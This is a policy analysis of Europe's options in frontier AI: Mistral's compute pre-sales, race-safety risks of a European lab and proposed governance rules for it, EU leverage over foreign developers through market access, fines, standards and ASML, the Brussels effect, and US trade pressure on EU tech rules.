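In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and about 44 megawatts of power. It is one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but about one twenty-seventh of the size planned for Abilene. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has also sold computing time from a planned gigawatt of capacity to ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts. At the price used above,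 building that gigawatt would cost about 17 times what Mistral raised in 2025. The advance orders should help Mistral borrow, and they are good evidence that large European companies want a European supplier, but not that the capacity will be ready on time.

Mistral therefore fits the third strategy better than the first. European governments can use it to keep a capable model and skilled engineers on the continent, but they shouldn't count on it to replace Mythos.

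### Would a European developer make AI safer?

Supporters of building frontier AI jointly argue that Europe cannot shape global rules for technology it doesn't understand. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* lists the technical capacity to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently as a requirement for influence. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), writing for the same think tank and RAND Europe, found that Europe is behind and has limited leverage over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in most intellectual work).

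The argument is stronger for evaluation than for development. Britain's AISI became influential without training a frontier model. The €1 billion the EU has committed for gigafactory time would fund AISI's £66 million annual budget for about 13 years. A European laboratory could always test its own models, but Europeans would still need permission to test American and Chinese models, which would probably remain more dangerous.

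Building frontier AI might give Europe a different kind of influence, a say in any slowdown the leading laboratories negotiate. Those laboratories would need the agreement of anyone who could overtake them while they wait, which would include a European laboratory near the frontier but not one two years behind. To gain this influence, Europe would have to become able to compete in the race it wants to restrain.

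Adding a European laboratory could easily make the AI race less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest race model, going from four evenly matched teams to five lowers each team's safety by a fifth, unless the teams were already completely safe. The model may exaggerate the effect of a public laboratory, whose owners might mind less if someone else won. But European governments that had spent hundreds of billions of euros would face great pressure to show results, and they would probably find a pause hardest to accept just before their first competitive model was ready.

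Slowing AI development already meets some resistance in Europe, even without a joint frontier project. When Amodei called for slower development in September, a spokesperson for Germany's digital minister said the ministry regarded a halt to AI development in Europe as unworkable, trend.at reported. The 2023 dispute over foundation models also suggests that a government with a national champion can become protective of it. A joint project would give 20 or more governments a champion. They might still support slower development for those in the lead but ask for an exception so that Europe could catch up, which Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to accept.

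Much of this would depend on the project's founding rules, which governments would have to settle before the laboratory trained any models. Four of these rules seem especially important.

- *Release decisions.* A safety board that doesn't answer to the laboratory's director should decide whether a model may be released or used internally. Otherwise the people under pressure to catch up would judge their own work.
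- *Outside supervision.* The AI Office should be able to inspect models from the start of training, including any that the laboratory never sells. Members would have to stop defence ministries from using the national security exception to take models out of its reach.
- *Pacing.* The treaty could commit the laboratory to join any verified slowdown that the leading American and Chinese developers accept, without asking for time to catch up first.
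- *Funding.* Staff and researchers should be paid during a pause, and the budget should not depend on sales or on release dates. The laboratory would then lose much less by waiting.

Europe would give up little by accepting the pacing rule while it remained behind, since its laboratory would have to slow down only if the leaders did. The rule would also be a useful test of governments' priorities, because any that refused to sign it would show their partners that they wanted a competitor more than influence over safety.

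## Can Europe influence AI developers based elsewhere?

Europe can change what foreign developers sell to Europeans, and sometimes what they sell everywhere. It has much less influence over how fast they train new models, because a company in Texas can start a training run without a European permit or European customers. Europe's most forceful measures also have the worst consequences for Europe, and since 2025 the US government has been making those consequences worse.

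### What means of influence does Europe have?

Europe's broadest influence over foreign developers comes from control of access to the EU market. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act, so a developer that wants European revenue has a reason to comply. The law firm Steptoe puts the market at 450 million consumers and argues that its size pushes large technology companies to align their practices worldwide with EU standards. But withdrawing a model would hurt its European users first, much as the American order did in June, and would not affect a developer with no European customers.

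The Commission also controls fines for models developed outside Europe. Fines change a developer's decision only if it expects to pay more in fines than it would to comply. Europe would spend little to collect the money but could lose a great deal if the United States retaliated.

National ministries, hospitals and city councils control most public procurement. EU public bodies spend around €2 trillion a year on all goods and services, but each buyer of AI is small. If a developer earns €10 billion a year in Europe, a €50 million contract is only 0.5% of that revenue. Governments that together bought €1 billion of its AI services a year on the same safety terms would account for a tenth, and the developer would have to take the terms seriously. If it still refused, they would have to settle for another model, which would matter most for cyber defence.

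Technical standards are an easier way for Europe to influence foreign developers. European standards bodies write them, usually at the Commission's request, and foreign companies can send experts to the committees. Once a developer has built an official test into its routine, it saves little by dropping the test for other markets. The main drawback for Europe is that standards take a long time to write, as the delay to those for high-risk AI systems showed.

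ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides on its export licences, although the US government also has some control because the machines contain American parts. Since 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch have withheld a licence to sell these machines to China. This is probably the largest influence any European government has had on AI training abroad, since it is one reason Chinese chips lag behind. However, it served American policy at least as much as Dutch policy.

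Using ASML against American developers would be much harder. Its customers are chip factories, so the Dutch government could not single out one careless AI company. Existing machines would keep running, so a shortage would take a long time to reach developers. It would also affect Europe's own gigafactories, which would need the same chips. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) says that the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. Cutting off the factories that supply Nvidia would almost certainly end that deal.

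Each government controls its own part in a diplomatic coalition. A joint statement rarely changes a company's plans, but the prospect of several countries adopting the same test might, because the company would have more revenue at stake and only one test to pass. Coalitions cost Europe little money, but they take time, and reaching agreement often means giving up some of the content, as the qualifying phrases in the Paris Call show.

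### Do the conditions for a Brussels effect hold?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU when global companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. She identified five conditions for this effect.

| Condition | What it requires | Does frontier AI meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market size | Losing the market must hurt | Yes for companies with many European customers; no for a model that its developer keeps in-house |
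| Regulatory capacity | The regulator must be able to enforce its rules | Strong legal powers, but few specialists and no fine yet |
| Strict rules | The EU must ask for more than other places do | Mostly, though California is clearer about internal use |
| Inelastic targets | Companies cannot escape the rules by moving | Yes for sales, because the rules follow the customer; no for research and training |
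| Non-divisibility | A separate version for Europe must cost more than following EU rules everywhere | It depends on the duty |

The last condition matters most for pacing. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a separate European version may require "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. No sensible company would train a €2 billion model twice to avoid a test. If the company tests whether the model helps people make weapons, the result also applies to the same model outside Europe. Security measures also need to cover every copy of the model's weights, because a thief could steal a copy kept elsewhere if only the European one were protected.

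Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A developer can filter answers for European users, leave out a feature or launch later, as Apple did with its AI features on iPhones. European rules on testing models can therefore spread quite easily, but rules on release timing probably won't.

### Has the predicted effect happened?

Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively expected companies to offer some EU-compliant products outside the EU (a *de facto* effect) and other governments to adopt similar laws (a *de jure* effect). They were most confident about high-risk products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. The EU's rules for these products don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so their main prediction is still untested.

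They were more cautious about foundation models, which the Commission's draft did not yet cover. They thought developers might follow EU requirements everywhere so that products built on their models would comply by default.

Companies' conduct since then fits this prediction, but for partly different reasons. The developers that signed the Code of Practice generally apply one safety framework to a model wherever they sell it. But Anthropic already had such a framework in 2023, and 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to write one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties began. The requirement to report accidents to the AI Office was newer, and OpenAI failed to meet it in May 2026.

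American state laws are also mixed evidence of European influence. California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025, eight weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and New York's governor signed one that December.

| | EU | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Give to the AI Office, under the Code | Publish | Publish |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
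| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws are similar enough that a large developer would avoid little work by leaving Europe. That helps the EU, but it does not show that the EU caused the American laws. California's law followed a stricter state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in a 2023 American executive order, not the one in the AI Act. European and American lawmakers could also have drawn on what the companies were already doing.

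California may be ahead of Europe in one respect. Its law requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a stage that European lawyers are still arguing about. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the federal government was unlikely to pass stricter rules than Europe's, but suggested that California's rules might influence federal ones. They did not expect the United States to copy much from Europe, and thought China was more likely to do so.

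### Pay, comply or leave?

Suppose a developer earns €50 billion a year worldwide, including €10 billion in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion. Suppose also that:

- the developer keeps 40 cents of each extra euro of sales after paying for computing, so leaving the EU would cost it €4 billion a year in profit;
- the direct cost of complying is €100 million a year, well above the published estimates for paperwork and evaluations;
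- a new model raises sales by 10% wherever the company releases it.

If complying delays the new model by two months in the EU alone, the company loses about €67 million in profit (€10 billion × 0.10 × 2/12 × 0.40). A two-month delay everywhere costs five times as much, about €333 million. The table adds the direct cost of complying.

| Choice | Two-month delay, EU only | Two-month delay everywhere | One-year delay everywhere |
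| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | €0.17 billion | €0.43 billion | €2.1 billion |
| Pay the maximum fine | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Leave the EU for a year | €4 billion | €4 billion | €4 billion |

Complying costs the company least if the delay is short, even if it applies to the model's release worldwide. If the release is delayed worldwide for a year, paying the fine costs less. Leaving the European market is the worst choice in all three cases. It would make sense only if complying reduced the company's profit by more than Europe contributes, for example because rivals used the year to take a quarter of its customers permanently.

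These figures assume that a fine is certain. If complying costs €0.17 billion, the company should comply if it sees more than an 11% chance of the maximum fine (0.17 ÷ 1.5). If complying requires a two-month worldwide delay, the chance has to exceed 29%. A regulator that rarely fines anyone could therefore get good paperwork from this developer but fail to get a delay.

Paying also doesn't entitle the company to continue, because the Commission can still order it to comply or take the model off the market. The company usually has a fourth option of launching on time in America and two months later in Europe. It then bears the small cost in the first column, and the rest of the world gets the model no later than it otherwise would.

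Companies sometimes leave part of the market. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that can process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta offered those models for free, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them. A threat to leave is much less believable from a company that earns a fifth of its income in Europe.

### What has American pressure changed?

The Trump administration objects mainly to two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that American complaints often bundle these laws with the AI Act.

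Europe seems to have conceded most on plans that were not yet law. The Commission floated a tax on digital companies in May 2025 but left it out of its budget proposal in July. TechCentral.ie's *EU expected to drop digital tax for Big Tech* (2025) called this a victory for American companies and President Trump, but the tax needed unanimous support from member states and might have failed without American pressure. Network usage fees are firmer evidence of American influence. Telecoms companies wanted large online services to pay these fees for the traffic they generate, and the EU confirmed in the joint statement with Washington that August that it would not adopt them.

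Pressure has also delayed enforcement. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) report in *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* that on 1 September 2025 the Commission shelved a fine on Google's advertising business hours before announcing it, after its own trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, opposed it and Washington lobbied against it. The EU was then waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% (Insurance Journal, 2025). Di Sario (2025) wrote in *Blackmail or realpolitik?* that some analysts called the delay good strategy, while critics saw capitulation. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, four days after shelving the fine, according to Tamsut (2025) in *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*.

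A similar dispute followed in 2026. Heise's *Halt of Google fine?* describes anger over reports that von der Leyen had held up another Google fine, this time under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission did fine Google €890 million under that law in July.

The EU has been firmest about laws already in force. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports that in November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if Europe rolled back its technology rules. The US tariff on those metals was 50%. Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, answered the same day that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation". In April 2026, Šefčovič offered a "digital dialogue" but no change to legislation,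 Euronews (2026) reported. The United States has since repeated its condition for a steel deal, according to an October 2026 Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

The European Parliament approved the Turnberry trade deal's tariff provisions on 16 June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, accepting a 15% ceiling on American tariffs for most EU exports. Stan (2026) notes in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the deal left open whether Europe's technology rules would survive American pressure.

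#### What could retaliation cost?

Within a day of the July fine, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against practices that Washington considers unreasonable or discriminatory, and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). By early December, no tariff tied to that fine had apparently taken effect. In November, the US trade representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). But according to USTR (2026), that case concerns excess manufacturing capacity, so it is not evidence of punishment for digital rules.

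The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost more than €5 billion a year, over three times the maximum fine in the example. American importers would pay part of it, but European car makers and steelworkers would also suffer for a decision about AI they had no part in.

Retaliation can also target European AI companies directly. When the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in December 2025, it named Mistral among the possible targets, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

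American threats can change a developer's decision even if they don't stop every fine. In the example with a two-month delay everywhere, a company that expects the maximum fine with a probability of 50% is better off complying. If American pressure lowers its estimate to 20%, it is better off taking the risk. Pressure on the Commission could therefore weaken the AI Act even if the text of the law stays the same.

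Judging by the record so far, the Act's existing duties seem fairly safe from formal repeal under American pressure. A new proposal, such as a mandatory waiting period, would be more vulnerable, because the US government would have years to fight it before it became law.

### Can Europe slow an industry based elsewhere?

The day after von der Leyen's September speech, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed response from members of the European Parliament. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. Soares and Jahangir reported that von der Leyen had said in the speech that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the greatest value from it. A region that accepts being a customer has considerable influence over developers, but usually only over the products it buys.

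Several cases show that Europe can change foreign companies' conduct:

- Apple gave iPhones everywhere a USB-C port in 2023, a year after the EU adopted a common charger law.
- OpenAI let ChatGPT users everywhere keep conversations out of training in April 2023, three days before it restored the service in Italy after a privacy order.
- X agreed in an Irish court in 2024 to stop training Grok on some European users' posts.
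- Meta committed to giving EU users a choice about personalised advertising under the Digital Markets Act, according to a European Commission briefing list.

The first two changes reached customers worldwide, but Meta's commitment covered only the EU. Apple has responded both ways. It changed the charging port everywhere because making two kinds of phone costs money. When the Digital Markets Act required it to allow rival app stores, it did so only in the EU, because a software setting costs little to vary.

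The Grok case is the most relevant to the sceptics' objection because it concerned training. A European regulator could intervene because the posts came from Europeans. The regulator influenced what X trained on, but had no power over the size of the next model or how soon X would finish it. The AI Act's duty to manage risks from development may likewise make training more careful, but it doesn't control how fast developers train their models.

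Even a complete European boycott would delay training at the developer in the example by less than half a year, assuming the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on training and doubles that budget every year. Losing its €10 billion of European revenue would cut the budget by a fifth, so the company would reach any planned level of spending about four months late. Investors might well cover the gap. The boycott would also badly hurt the company's European customers.

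Europe has legal power over testing, security and accident reports for models sold there, and all three matter however fast AI develops. The sceptics are therefore mostly wrong if they mean that Europe has no influence over safety, although they are mostly right that it has little influence over the pace of training.

### What would partners add?

The economies of the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan together are about half the size of the EU's. If the developer's sales were proportional to the size of each economy, the four markets would provide €15 billion of its €50 billion, and leaving them all would cost it €6 billion a year in profit, compared with €4 billion for leaving the EU alone. The United Kingdom would add experienced testers. Japan makes other essential chip-making equipment and, like the Netherlands, restricted some exports to China in 2023. Joint testing would give developers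 a reason to cooperate, because they would not have to repeat similar evaluations in each place.

But none of the three has a law like the AI Act for frontier models, so they could share results sooner than they could impose penalties. They are also vulnerable to American pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington (Ford, 2025, *US, Canada trade talks to resume after digital tax scrapped*), though Britain kept its own. According to CER's *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025), Britain softened criticism of its online safety law by presenting it as a tool against paedophiles, terrorists and criminals, although the law is in many ways more onerous than the EU's. Governments may likewise meet less resistance to AI rules if they present them as protection against cyberattacks.

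Countries that copy European regulation now put their trade with the United States at risk. The US trade representative said it would treat countries with an "EU-style strategy" like the EU, according to Fortune (2025). Siegmann and Anderljung had expected trade with the EU to encourage countries to adopt similar AI laws, but they wrote before the risk to American trade gave countries a reason not to. Not every country has been deterred. In September 2025 Brazil's government sent its Congress a bill with provisions like those of the Digital Markets Act, and according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*, the government has not withdrawn it despite a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's trade practices.

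Only the United States and China can limit most frontier training directly, because they govern the places where it happens. They have about 86% of the world's computing capacity, by the rough estimates given earlier, so a pacing agreement without them could cover at most 14%. They alone can inspect data centres on their territory, limit models that companies use only internally, and decide what their armed forces may build. Each would also want the other to accept the same limits. Soares and Jahangir reported that American officials already argue that slowing down would give China an advantage, and no European law can remove that concern. Europe could help with verification, since Washington and Beijing might each accept European inspectors more readily than the other's.
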